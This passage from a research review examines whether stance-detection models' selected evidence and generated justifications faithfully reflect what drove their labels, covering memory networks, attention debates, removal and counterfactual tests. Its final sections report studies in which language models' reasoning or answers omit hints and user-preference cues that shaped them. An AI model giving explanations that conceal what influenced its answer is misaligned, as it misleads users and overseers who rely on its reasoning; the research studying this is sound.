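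The paper attributes the low precision mainly to the lack of marked evidence in the training data. A second dataset did have evidence marked, at least for testing.

### Arabic articles with marked evidence

In *Integrating Stance Detection and Fact Checking in a Unified Corpus*, Baly, Mohtarami and colleagues (2018) collected 3,042 pairs, each consisting of a claim and an Arabic article. Crowd workers labeled the stance of each article and, when they chose "agree" or "disagree", marked the passages that led them to that label. The corpus has 474 articles labeled "agree" but only 87 labeled "disagree".

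Mohtarami, Glass and Nakov (2019), in *Contrastive Language Adaptation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection*, trained essentially the same memory network on this corpus and the English challenge data together. They added a term to the training loss that pulled English and Arabic examples with the same label closer together and pushed those with different labels apart. They then ranked the paragraphs of the Arabic articles by Q_j and compared the ranking with the marked evidence. Their reported precision was 40.2%, 55.9%, 66.0%, 72.7% and 79.2% at ranks 1 to 5.

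It is strange that precision rises with rank, and the researchers do not define the measure. If it were the share of the first k paragraphs that are correct, the first four would contain 4 × 0.727 = 2.91 correct paragraphs on average, and the first five would contain 5 × 0.792 = 3.96. The fifth paragraph would then add 1.05 correct paragraphs, which is impossible if every article has at least five paragraphs. If the figures described each rank separately, as in the English experiment, the fifth paragraph would be good evidence twice as often as the first, and the ranking would be nearly reversed.

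Precision at k here most likely means the share of articles with at least one marked paragraph among the first k, which cannot fall as k grows. *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* (Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni, 2021) defines "precision at K" this way for a similar kind of network.

Random guessing also improves with rank on this measure. In an article with nine paragraphs, two of them marked, random guessing would find a marked paragraph 22% of the time with one guess and 83% of the time with five. With only one marked paragraph, it would succeed 11% and 56% of the time. The 40.2% at rank 1 is therefore the most informative of the five results, while the 79.2% at rank 5 may be no better than chance. Mohtarami, Glass and Nakov found that their model beat other memory networks by 11 to 16 points, but they did not compare it with random guessing.

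### Whether the scores explain the label

Mohtarami and colleagues say a major advantage of their model is that it "can explain its predictions". The claim has some basis, because the similarity scores are part of the computation that produces the label, and changing them can change the label. However, a score can influence the label without showing why the model chose that label over another.

One problem is that the scores measure how closely a passage relates to the claim, not whether it supports the claim. Mohtarami and colleagues give the example of a claim that the singer Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million contract for a Led Zeppelin reunion. Their "agree" passage says that Plant turned down £500 million to re-form the group. In their "disagree" passage, Plant's publicist calls a report of the rejected reunion "rubbish". Both passages name Plant and Led Zeppelin, and the denial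 shares one more word with the claim, "reunion".

A system built on word overlap can detect relatedness well and still miss most of the disagreement. *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses word counts and a TF-IDF similarity score. It told related from unrelated articles with 96.55% accuracy, but it recognized only 46 of the 697 articles that disagreed with the claim. It labeled 356 of the rest "discuss" and 179 "agree".

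Training adjusts the learned matrices to predict the label, so they could capture more than relatedness. But one of Mohtarami and colleagues' examples suggests that the displayed scores are still hard to interpret. The claim is that someone photographed a 50-foot crab off the English coast, and the model correctly labels an article "disagree". The snippet with the clearest denial, "biologist has killed off claims", scores −0.0008. A snippet ending in "giant crab is", which merely repeats the claim, scores 0.0033, the highest in the paragraph.

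Mohtarami and colleagues suggest that such small or negative scores help the model predict correctly. If they are right, the low scores are the evidence for "disagree", and showing only the highest-scoring snippets leaves that evidence out. A low score would still be ambiguous, because an unrelated paragraph also gets one.

A model can receive the right passage and still misjudge whether it agrees or disagrees with the claim. Baly and colleagues replaced the articles labeled "agree" or "disagree" with the passages that annotators had marked, and gave the memory network full articles for the other two labels. Its macro-F1 rose from 41.6 to 55.2, but its F1 was only 31.3 on "disagree", compared with 86.9 on "agree". These scores overstate the model's ability, because a short input revealed that the label was one of those two. The later Arabic model showed a similar gap. It found marked evidence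 more often than the earlier memory networks, but its F1 on "disagree" was 11.6, slightly below the 12.2 that the best of those networks achieved.

The label also depends on inputs the explanation doesn't show. The final classifier receives an average over all the stored paragraphs, including those the model ranked low. It also receives the claim vectors directly. If hoaxes tend to have sensational headlines, the model could learn to predict "disagree" for a sensational claim almost regardless of the article, and it would still display its top snippets.

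In one version of the model, the snippets leave out even more of what can affect the label. Mohtarami and colleagues also gave the classifier word counts for the whole article, bypassing the memory. This raised accuracy from 87.27% to 88.57% and the number of trainable parameters from 377,500 to 105 million. A denial in the twentieth paragraph could then decide the label, but the snippets would still come from the first nine paragraphs.

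The precision figures measure how plausible the selected evidence is, so they cannot show whether it is faithful. They are based on whether people thought a snippet was a good reason, or whether annotators had marked the same paragraph. Mohtarami and colleagues did not delete the top snippets and run the model again, which would have tested their influence directly.

Ruggeri and colleagues' experiments suggest that the memory can have little influence on the label, though they tested contracts rather than stance. Their networks decide whether a clause in a website's terms of service is unfair, and the memory holds legal reasons why a clause might be unfair. For clauses that let a company end its service at will, one network trained only on labels never scored any stored reason above 0.5, the threshold for counting it as used. It still reached an F1 of 0.602, slightly better than two simple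 networks without a memory.

They then trained networks to give higher scores to the reasons that legal experts had chosen. In a version built on the small language model DistilBERT, the share of these unfair clauses for which the network used its memory rose from 22% to 100%. The top-ranked reason was correct for 44% of them, up from 7%. F1 rose only from 0.705 to 0.737, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in classification performance. The explanations came much closer to the experts' choices while the labels stayed about as accurate, as one would expect if the stored reasons had little influence on the labels.

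In a separate test on finding claims in Wikipedia articles, a similar network correctly classified a sentence arguing that gods are superfluous as a claim, but the supporting evidence it ranked highest was a passage on the Catholic Church's teaching that reason can prove God's existence. Ruggeri and colleagues note that the network failed to capture the claim's stance towards the evidence. They describe attention weights, the scores these networks use to select passages, as a plausible but "not necessarily faithful" account of a decision, though researchers still dispute this.

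## Comparing selected evidence with generated justifications

For the post about the snowless winter, a system that selects evidence might highlight "cut the money for wind farms". A language model might instead write that the author objects to cuts to wind farms and therefore sees climate change as a real concern. Both explanations fit the label "favor", but they tend to be wrong in different ways.

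| | Selected evidence | Generated justification |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the computation | In a memory network, the scores that rank the passages also help to produce the label | It can affect the label only if the model writes it first |
| Direction of stance | Missing, since a score shows how well a passage matches the claim and not which side it takes | Stated outright |
| Unstated premises | Missing | It can include them, such as "people who defend wind farms worry about the climate" |
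| Checking against the text | Easy, because the words are in the post or article | Possible for quotations and paraphrases, but not for premises |
| Typical failure | A passage that repeats the claim without taking a side | A sensible reason that had nothing to do with the label |

### Passages that take no side

*Stance Detection with Explanations* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2024) objects that earlier systems, including Mohtarami and colleagues' memory network, tend to give explanations that are "only semantically related to the claim without expressing an actual stance". For example, the top snippet from the giant-crab article only repeated part of the claim.

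Their own system shows that selected evidence can support or oppose a claim. It splits an article into clauses or sentences, arranges them in a tree according to their role in the argument, labels each one pro or con, and combines those labels into an overall label for the article. In one example, where the claim is that capitalism is a better system than socialism, it labels "There are some positive things about Socialism" as con, with a confidence of 0.77, and a clause about countries being wealthier under capitalism as pro, with a confidence of 0.80. It labels the article as a whole pro.

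The system computes its verdict from these smaller labels, so they are part of what caused it. But each label comes from a separate classifier that gives no reason, so a user learns that the system labeled the sentence about socialism as con, but not why.

A language model can output a direction without any of this machinery, but that output need not have caused the label, and the direction can be wrong. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict outcomes such as company bankruptcy from financial data. They also prompted each model to classify the impact of given features as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the answers with SHAP, a method that estimates a feature's effect by changing its value and rerunning the model. The best model's answers matched SHAP for 57.2% of features on average, where guessing would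 match a third.

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the names of the features. A stance model could make a similar mistake with a phrase that only sounds environmentally friendly. However, this evidence is indirect because they asked the models about features in general, not about the reasons for a particular prediction.

### Removing the words an explanation names

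If the highlighted words mattered, deleting them should change the model's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with evidence marked by people, defined two measures based on this idea. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label when it reads the full text x, and let r be the selected words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

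sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model became less sure without the selected words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means those words alone were nearly enough.

Suppose a classifier gives "favor" a probability of 0.90 for the winter post. With invented figures for three phrases, the measures come out as follows:

| Phrase | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
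|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cut the money for wind farms" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "No snow again this winter" | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| "What a disgrace" | 0.93 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.60 |

This classifier relied mostly on the mention of wind farms. A justification that gave equal weight to the missing snow would be misleading, even if it sounded sensible. The negative score for "What a disgrace" means the classifier became slightly more confident without it.

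For methods that score every word instead of picking a phrase, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also remove words in random order for comparison, which is essential because deleting half of almost any post will affect its label.

Removal tests can mislead in several ways:

- **Redundant evidence.** Suppose that either the snow or the wind farms would be enough for "favor". Deleting one phrase then barely changes the probability, although deleting both might cut it to 0.35. Each phrase gets a low comprehensiveness score even though the model uses both.
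- **A fixed answer.** A model that always gives "favor" a probability of 0.90 scores zero on both measures for any phrase. A comprehensiveness of zero correctly suggests that the phrase had no influence, but a sufficiency of zero makes it look as if the phrase alone was enough. Running the model on a blank post reveals the problem.
- **Neutral labels.** When a post is neutral because it has nothing to do with the target, there is no evidence to delete. The label stays neutral whatever the researcher removes.

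A researcher can apply the same test to a generated justification by asking the model which words mattered and deleting them. This tests the list of words but not the reasoning in the justification. A classifier that outputs "favor" for any text containing "wind farms" would pass by listing "wind farms", even if its justification discussed the author's worries about warming.

### The dispute over attention

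Sukhbaatar and colleagues' memory network assigns weights to stored sentences, much as many networks assign attention weights to single words. A long-running dispute over attention is therefore also relevant to memory networks.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. It also reported that very different weights could give practically the same prediction. If a network answers "favor" both when most of the weight is on the snow and when most of it is on the wind farms, neither set of weights looks like the reason for the label.

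Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on correlation convincing but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without retraining the part of the network that produces them. Film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, which the network reduces to a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

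They then gave every word equal weight to check whether the networks needed learned attention. This lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on predicting diabetes from hospital notes. They concluded that there is no point in using the learned weights as an explanation where equal weights work just as well.

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while using different weights. On film reviews, one network reached an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, with very different weights. But the new weights were much worse at picking out useful words. A simpler network that could not see context had an F1 of 0.700 when it used the new weights to weight words, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights.

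So the original attention weights did contain information about which words matter, although a network can make the same predictions with different ones. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained classifiers and similarly found that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

DeYoung and colleagues' removal tests gave less favourable results for attention. They compared it with gradients and with LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, comprehensiveness was 0.037 for attention, 0.059 for gradients and 0.212 for LIME, compared with 0.034 for random words. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, though it may have an advantage because, like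 the test, it works by altering the input. On five of the seven, attention agreed best with the evidence that people had marked, so it was often more plausible than faithful.

A stricter design avoids much of the dispute by passing only the selected words to the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues treat such systems as faithful by construction, since the classifier cannot have used anything else. Mohtarami and colleagues' memory network doesn't qualify, because its classifier also receives the claim and an average over all the stored paragraphs. Wiegreffe and Pinter's check would still be easy to run on it by giving every paragraph equal weight. If accuracy doesn't drop, the ranking of paragraphs explains little.

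### Attention on stance data

The main removal test on stance data comes from Jayaram and Allaway (2021), in *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*. They asked crowd workers to mark the most important words in comments from VAST. In a comment about the Olympics in Brazil, one worker marked "no one here" in a sentence saying that no one there was excited about the games. Workers marked 26% of the words on average, and 44% of the marked words were stopwords (very common words such as "no"). They marked a word from the topic in only about half of the examples. Marked words can therefore be good evidence and still mean little to someone who sees only those words.

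Jayaram and Allaway trained a stance classifier based on BERT, a small language model, with an extra penalty when its attention differed from the workers' choices, which they had for 519 training examples. To test the attention weights, they masked the 10% of words with the highest weights, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured macro-F1 each time. A smaller area under the resulting curve means performance fell sooner, which suggests a more faithful ranking.

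| Order of masking | Trained with human choices | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | .353 | .358 |
| Gradient × input | .285 | .326 |
| Attention | .264 | .299 |

Gradient × input multiplies each word's gradient by its vector. Attention did better than this method in both classifiers, which counts in attention's favor after the negative results on other tasks.

Training on the human choices also seems to have changed the classifier itself. The gap between attention and random masking grew from 0.059 to 0.089, and the gap for gradients grew from 0.032 to 0.068. If training had only made the attention weights look more human, the gap for gradients should not have grown too. More likely, the classifier came to depend more heavily on fewer words. Its macro-F1 was 0.673 with or without the human choices.

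Jayaram and Allaway's conclusion that users can trust attention as an explanation of their model is too strong, because they compared attention with only one other method, and not with LIME. They also measured F1 against the correct labels, not the model's own. The model makes many mistakes (its macro-F1 is 0.673), and if masking a word corrects one, F1 rises even though the word clearly influenced the original label.

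In a sample of 50 wrong predictions, Jayaram and Allaway also found that 68% of the highlights had problems with meaning, such as leaving out a negation or failing to account for sarcasm.

### Asking a model which words mattered

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares the words models give when asked for a rationale to words selected using attention or gradients. It uses FEVER, e-SNLI (which tests whether one sentence follows from another) and a set of medical biographies. None of these is a stance task, though FEVER is close.

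The researchers ran the faithfulness test on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model had to name as many words as people had marked in the same text, and the other methods chose the same number. The researchers then masked the words and counted how often the model's label changed.

Before the models had any training on the tasks, the test was often useless. Mistral's e-SNLI labels did not change even when the researchers masked the whole input, because the model was heavily biased towards one label. The researchers therefore trained the models on each task and ran the test again. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed on the two larger datasets:

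| Task and model | Random words | Model's own list | Attention | Gradient × input | Words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 27.0 | 16.3 | 43.7 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 26.7 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 28.3 | 22.3 | 29.7 | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 5.0 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 11.3 | 14.3 |
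| FEVER, Llama 3 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 18.0 |

The words selected by gradient × input changed more labels than the model's own list in all nine comparisons across the three tasks. On e-SNLI, two of the models chose words that had less effect than random ones. The words people marked also changed more labels than the model's list every time, so these models were worse than human annotators at identifying the words that affected their own labels.

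The result is less favorable to memory networks than it looks. Attention is closer to a memory network's scores than gradients are, but it beat the model's list in only five of the nine comparisons and tied in two. On FEVER, gradient × input changed only 8 to 13 more labels out of 300 than the model's list did.

The models may have done poorly partly because they failed to follow instructions. Fayyaz and colleagues note that the models sometimes gave the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text. When a list has too few usable words, less of the text is masked, so fewer labels change. Newer models follow instructions much better, so these results are a poor guide to how well they would do.

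Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a removal test that needs no probabilities, so it also works on models that return only text. They asked a model to list the words it needed to classify a text, and replaced those words with a redaction marker. In a new session, they asked the model to classify the redacted text, with "unknown" as an option. The explanation passed if the model could no longer give a label.

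The results depended heavily on the model and the task. The largest Llama 2 model listed important words well for e-SNLI-style sentence pairs and for simple questions about where someone is, but not for film reviews. Mistral, a much smaller model, was far better than the others on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general, and saw no reason to trust free-form explanations that this kind of test cannot check.

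They tested only texts that the model had classified correctly. Fayyaz and colleagues criticize this choice because it can exclude more than half of a dataset. In stance classification, it would also exclude the cases where an analyst most needs to know what went wrong. A stance version of the test would also have to keep "unknown" separate from "neutral", since a model could reasonably call a heavily redacted post neutral.

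### Removing steps from a generated rationale

Researchers can also delete parts of the generated text instead of the input. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had large models judge whether claims were real or fake and explain their verdicts in steps, often more than ten. They then removed one step at a time and measured the change in the log probability of the label.

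Even when the label was correct, 42.85% of the steps had a negative effect, meaning the label became more likely without them. Most steps had an effect close to zero. Wang and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of steps that could support the label. Two steps were enough for about 2.8% of the rationales, and four or fewer were enough for about 12.9%.

Those last figures are probably too low. As printed, the condition for "enough" is

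log P(label | best steps) ≥ 0.99 × log P(label | all steps)

Log probabilities are negative, so multiplying by 0.99 raises the threshold. If the label's log probability is −0.100 with the full rationale, it has to reach −0.099 with the shorter one. The shorter rationale must therefore make the label slightly more likely, although the aim was presumably to allow a slightly lower probability.

The probabilities also seem to come from a small model that Wang and colleagues were training, not from the larger models that wrote the rationales. In that case, the results show which steps help the small model reach the label, and a step that doesn't help it may still have influenced the larger model that wrote it. The method still suits their purpose of selecting training data. Their 200,000 selected rationales produced a more accurate small model than all 598,000 rationales with correct labels.

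### Masked text is unnatural

Deleting "cut the money for wind farms" from the winter post leaves "and now they want to. What a disgrace." Few people write like that, so a model may change its label because the text is garbled rather than because the evidence is missing. The problem is worse when testing sufficiency, because the model may see only a few words. Fayyaz and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and cite earlier work in which different ways of disturbing the input led to different conclusions about which words mattered.

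Madsen and colleagues partly address the concern that masked text is unfamiliar to the model. They also asked models to rewrite the text with the important words redacted, arguing that text a model writes cannot be unfamiliar to it. The results were similar to those from masking the listed words, so they concluded that masking causes no problems.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A model can write a text full of redaction markers when told to, even if it saw few such texts in training. Both versions contain the same markers, so the markers could distort the label in the same way in both.

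Comparing the effect of masking the chosen words with that of masking random words helps, because random masking also produces strange text. The control is incomplete, since removing a verb damages a sentence more than removing "again". Testing more than one removal method also helps. If an explanation passes when the researcher deletes the words but fails when a marker replaces them, the result reflects the removal method more than the explanation.

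### A direct comparison

No one seems to have published a comparison of a memory network and generated justifications on the same stance data. The nearest parallel is in law, where *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) covers both a model with attention over the sentences of a case and prompted language models. It tests the attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and checking whether the predictions change.

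A similar experiment on the Fake News Challenge could work like this:

1. Train the memory network and an open language model on the same stance labels. Give both only the first nine paragraphs of each article, since that is all the memory network stores.
2. Take the memory network's top-ranked paragraph. Ask the language model for a label, a justification and the paragraph that mattered most.
3. Remove each system's chosen paragraph from its own input and measure how much the probability of its original label falls.
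4. Repeat this with a random paragraph and with the one that shares the most words with the claim.
5. Swap the choices, so that the memory network loses the language model's paragraph and vice versa.

Swapping the systems' selected evidence would help show whether a system identified the evidence it used or just found the most informative part of the article. If the language model's selection affects the memory network as much as it affects the language model, the selection may not reveal anything specific about how the language model reached its label.

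The raw falls in probability would not be comparable, because one system may depend on the article more than the other. Suppose the memory network's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60 without its chosen paragraph and to 0.30 without any paragraphs. The chosen paragraph then accounts for 0.20 of the total 0.50 fall, or 40%. If the language model's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85 without its chosen paragraph and to 0.75 without any, that paragraph accounts for 0.10 of the total 0.20 fall, or 50%. Removing the chosen paragraph lowers the memory network's probability more, but the language model's paragraph accounts for a larger share of the article's effect.

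The challenge's test data include 697 articles that disagree with their claims, which should be enough to study that label separately. A removal test would also leave the most unanswered for this label. In the wind farm article, deleting the mayor's denial could show that the paragraph affected the model's label, but not that it did so because it was a denial. A researcher would have to change what the mayor says to test that.

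## Changing the post to see whether the justification names what mattered

In the wind farm article, a researcher could rewrite the mayor's denial as a confirmation and see whether the label moves from "disagree" to "agree". An edit like this can also test a justification:

1. Record the label and justification for the original post.
2. Make one small change and run the model again in a new session.
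3. If the label changes, check whether the new justification mentions the change.

Suppose a model labels the snowless-winter post "favor" and gives the usual justification about warming and wind farms. A researcher then adds #VoteRepublican to the end of the post. The label changes to "against", and the new justification reads, "The author calls the money for wind farms a disgrace, so they do not see climate change as a real concern." Only the hashtag is new, so it changed the label, but the justification doesn't mention it. Anyone who read only the new justification would think the model had based the label on the author's words about wind farms.

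Relying on the hashtag could be reasonable, since Republicans are more likely than Democrats to doubt that climate change is a serious problem. The test is only whether the justification mentions this reliance, so "The hashtag suggests a Republican author" would pass. The researcher should first run the unedited post several times, because if its label varies from run to run, a single change after the edit may be chance.

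### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into an automatic test. One of its examples comes from e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", since the man might not be tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction". The explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is absurd and does not mention the color.

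To find such words, they trained a small model to fill gaps in a text so that it would fit a given label. They then asked it for insertions that fit a different label, trying four places in each text and four insertions in each place. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. An explanation failed if an insertion changed the label and none of the inserted words appeared in the explanation.

They tested models built on T5, using e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. With both kinds of insertion combined, they found failures for 31% to 37% of the e-SNLI examples and 43% to 59% of the common-sense examples. These figures also depend on how easily a model's labels change, so a model with very stable labels would score well even if its explanations never mentioned anything relevant. The examples where the label did change are more informative. Among these, the explanation left out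 the insertion in about half of the e-SNLI examples and in more than 80% of those from one of the common-sense datasets.

Some of these models explained before giving the label and others afterwards. Neither order produced consistently more faithful explanations, and the models that explained first did slightly worse in most comparisons, even though a reason written first can influence the label.

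### Measuring how far the label moves

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out two flaws in this test. The test counts only changes of label, so an edit that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not. It also never penalizes an explanation for mentioning too much. A justification that repeated the whole post would always pass, because it would contain the inserted word, but it wouldn't show which parts of the post mattered.

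Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test, asks whether explanations mention an edit more often when it has a larger effect. For each edit, let P be the model's probabilities for the labels beforehand and Q its probabilities afterwards. The impact of the edit is

I = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

Suppose the hashtag lowers "favor" from 0.80 to 0.35, raises "against" from 0.10 to 0.55, and leaves "neutral" at 0.10. Its impact is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45 + 0) = 0.45. Here it is with three other invented edits to the winter post:

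| Edit | Impact | In the new justification? |
|---|---|---|
| "useless" before "wind farms" | 0.60 | Yes |
| "mild" before "winter" | 0.10 | No |
| "public" before "money" | 0.05 | No |
| "#VoteRepublican" at the end | 0.45 | No |

Let M be 1 if the justification mentions the edit and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the ordinary correlation between I and M:

r = Σ (I − mean I)(M − mean M) / √[Σ (I − mean I)² × Σ (M − mean M)²]

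The mean impact is 0.30 and the mean of M is 0.25, which gives r = 0.30 / √(0.215 × 0.75) ≈ 0.75. If the justification had also mentioned the hashtag, r would be 0.97. If it had repeated the whole post each time, M would always be 1 and r would be undefined.

This model gets a fairly high score of 0.75 even though its justifications omit the hashtag, which is probably what an analyst would most want to know about. The correlation gives no extra weight to politically sensitive edits. A real test also needs thousands of edits, since a correlation over four could easily be due to chance.

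Siegel and colleagues tried both tests on Llama 2 models, inserting random adjectives and adverbs. These are the results for the largest model when it gave the label first:

| Task | Label changes left unmentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (spotting the nonsensical sentence) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the older test and worst on the newer one. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention important and unimportant words almost equally often.

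### Longer explanations and larger models

In a follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families. In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground and someone else entering a building, and the model had to say whether the man was outdoors. Surprisingly, calling the building "greyish" moved Qwen2.5-72B from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", meaning that the text implied he was outdoors, but the model's explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

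They found that the correlational test favors short explanations, because random insertions rarely change a label. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 14 of 1,000 insertions change the label. One model's short explanations mention 7 of those 14 and 49 of the other 986. Another model's long explanations mention all 14, but also 394 of the others. If impact is recorded as 1 or 0, as mentions are, the short explanations score 0.23 and the long ones 0.14, even though only the long ones mention every insertion that changed the label.

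Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called F-AUROC. They prompt each model for explanations of several lengths and, at each length, record how often the explanations mention edits that changed the label and how often they mention the other edits. F-AUROC combines these rates into a score from 0.5, no better than chance, to 1. Because it uses rates, the score doesn't depend on how rare the edits that changed the label are. It also doesn't require probabilities from the model, so it works on commercial models that return only text.

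Larger models in each family scored higher on F-AUROC, and all the measures rose with task accuracy. But Siegel and colleagues caution that these were common-sense tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people would approve of. In stance labeling, a model may instead rely on a post author's political party or writing style, and a justification that mentioned this could sound prejudiced.

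### What a pass leaves open

These tests check only whether the justification contains a word, not what it says about that word. "The #VoteRepublican hashtag is obviously sarcastic" would pass because it mentions the hashtag, even though it gives the hashtag the opposite of the role it had. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation can do well if it contains the right words.

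A pass is also evidence only about the justification for the edited post. The model may mention the hashtag that a researcher added but omit whatever led it to label the original post "favor". Nor does a pass show whether the model would mention cues that nobody thought to insert.

A failure can also be inconclusive. The hashtag might affect the label by making the model read "What a disgrace" as a complaint about spending money on wind farms. A justification that cites this phrase without mentioning the hashtag would then be incomplete but partly accurate. Atanasova and colleagues assume that such indirect effects are rare but did not test this. Some researchers object more broadly that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

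### Planted cues and reasoning models

Researchers can also plant a cue they expect to bias the model, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the answer follows the hint and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something important. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this approach well known and found that explanations could omit the influence of social bias, among other factors.

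Two years later, Chen and colleagues applied it to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me*'s own experiments found acknowledgments in 95.5% of the same model's reasoning traces. The two studies used different questions, hints and ways of detecting an acknowledgment, so neither number is a fixed property of the model.

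The more useful result for stance labelling is that a model's reasoning can acknowledge a hint much more often than its answers do. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%. Someone who saves only the label and its one-sentence justification could lose the model's only mention of the cue.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, argue that mentioning a cue isn't enough, because a model can note once that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side without saying that it is tailoring its answer. They tested 15 recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. The cue was the user's preference, either stated or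 left for the model to infer from material such as emails. It appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files.

They measured how often an answer matched the preference but the reasoning included no decision to follow it. If half the answers match and the reasoning includes that decision in 60% of those, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20%. The rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for every model when the cue came from a tool. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them and widened it for four.

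Some of this may be coincidence. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference, but the researchers ran each scenario with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side could match it about half the time and would have no decision to report. They reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had no firm position without the cue. But if models ignore tool results more often, that could still explain part of the gap.

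These models were answering for a user rather than labeling someone else's stance. The closest equivalent in stance detection would be a system that looks up the author's profile before labeling a post. Gema and colleagues' results suggest testing that profile separately, even if the model reliably reports cues in the post itself.

Two smaller findings also count against using acknowledgment to measure influence. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to make it acknowledge cues more often, but the rate of hidden cue use still ranged from about 0.19 to 0.77, depending on the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.006 between acknowledgment of an authority cue and the cue's effect inside the model, but it covers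 only about 30 reasoning traces, too few to be conclusive.

### Changing a concept instead of a word

People usually explain a decision by referring to ideas such as someone's age or political views, which may take several words to express. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore edit whole concepts. They first have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite it with one of them changed or removed. They then collect 50 responses to each version from the model under test, and calculate two numbers for each concept:

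- **Effect:** how much the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
- **Implied effect:** the share of explanations suggesting that the concept influenced the answer.

The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts.

One question says that a rich man and a low-income man had signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as an option. GPT-4o's results were:

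| Concept | Effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly mattered, and never their wealth, which mattered most.

A correlation over three concepts is very unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a Bayesian hierarchical model, in which each estimate also uses data from similar cases. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across a dataset, and that a language model's explanations are about equally faithful from one question to the next. The three rows above give a correlation of −0.50 on their own, while the published estimate is −0.34, closer to the dataset's average of 0.56. If the language model is unusually unfaithful on one question, its explanations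 for that question will therefore look closer to average than they are.

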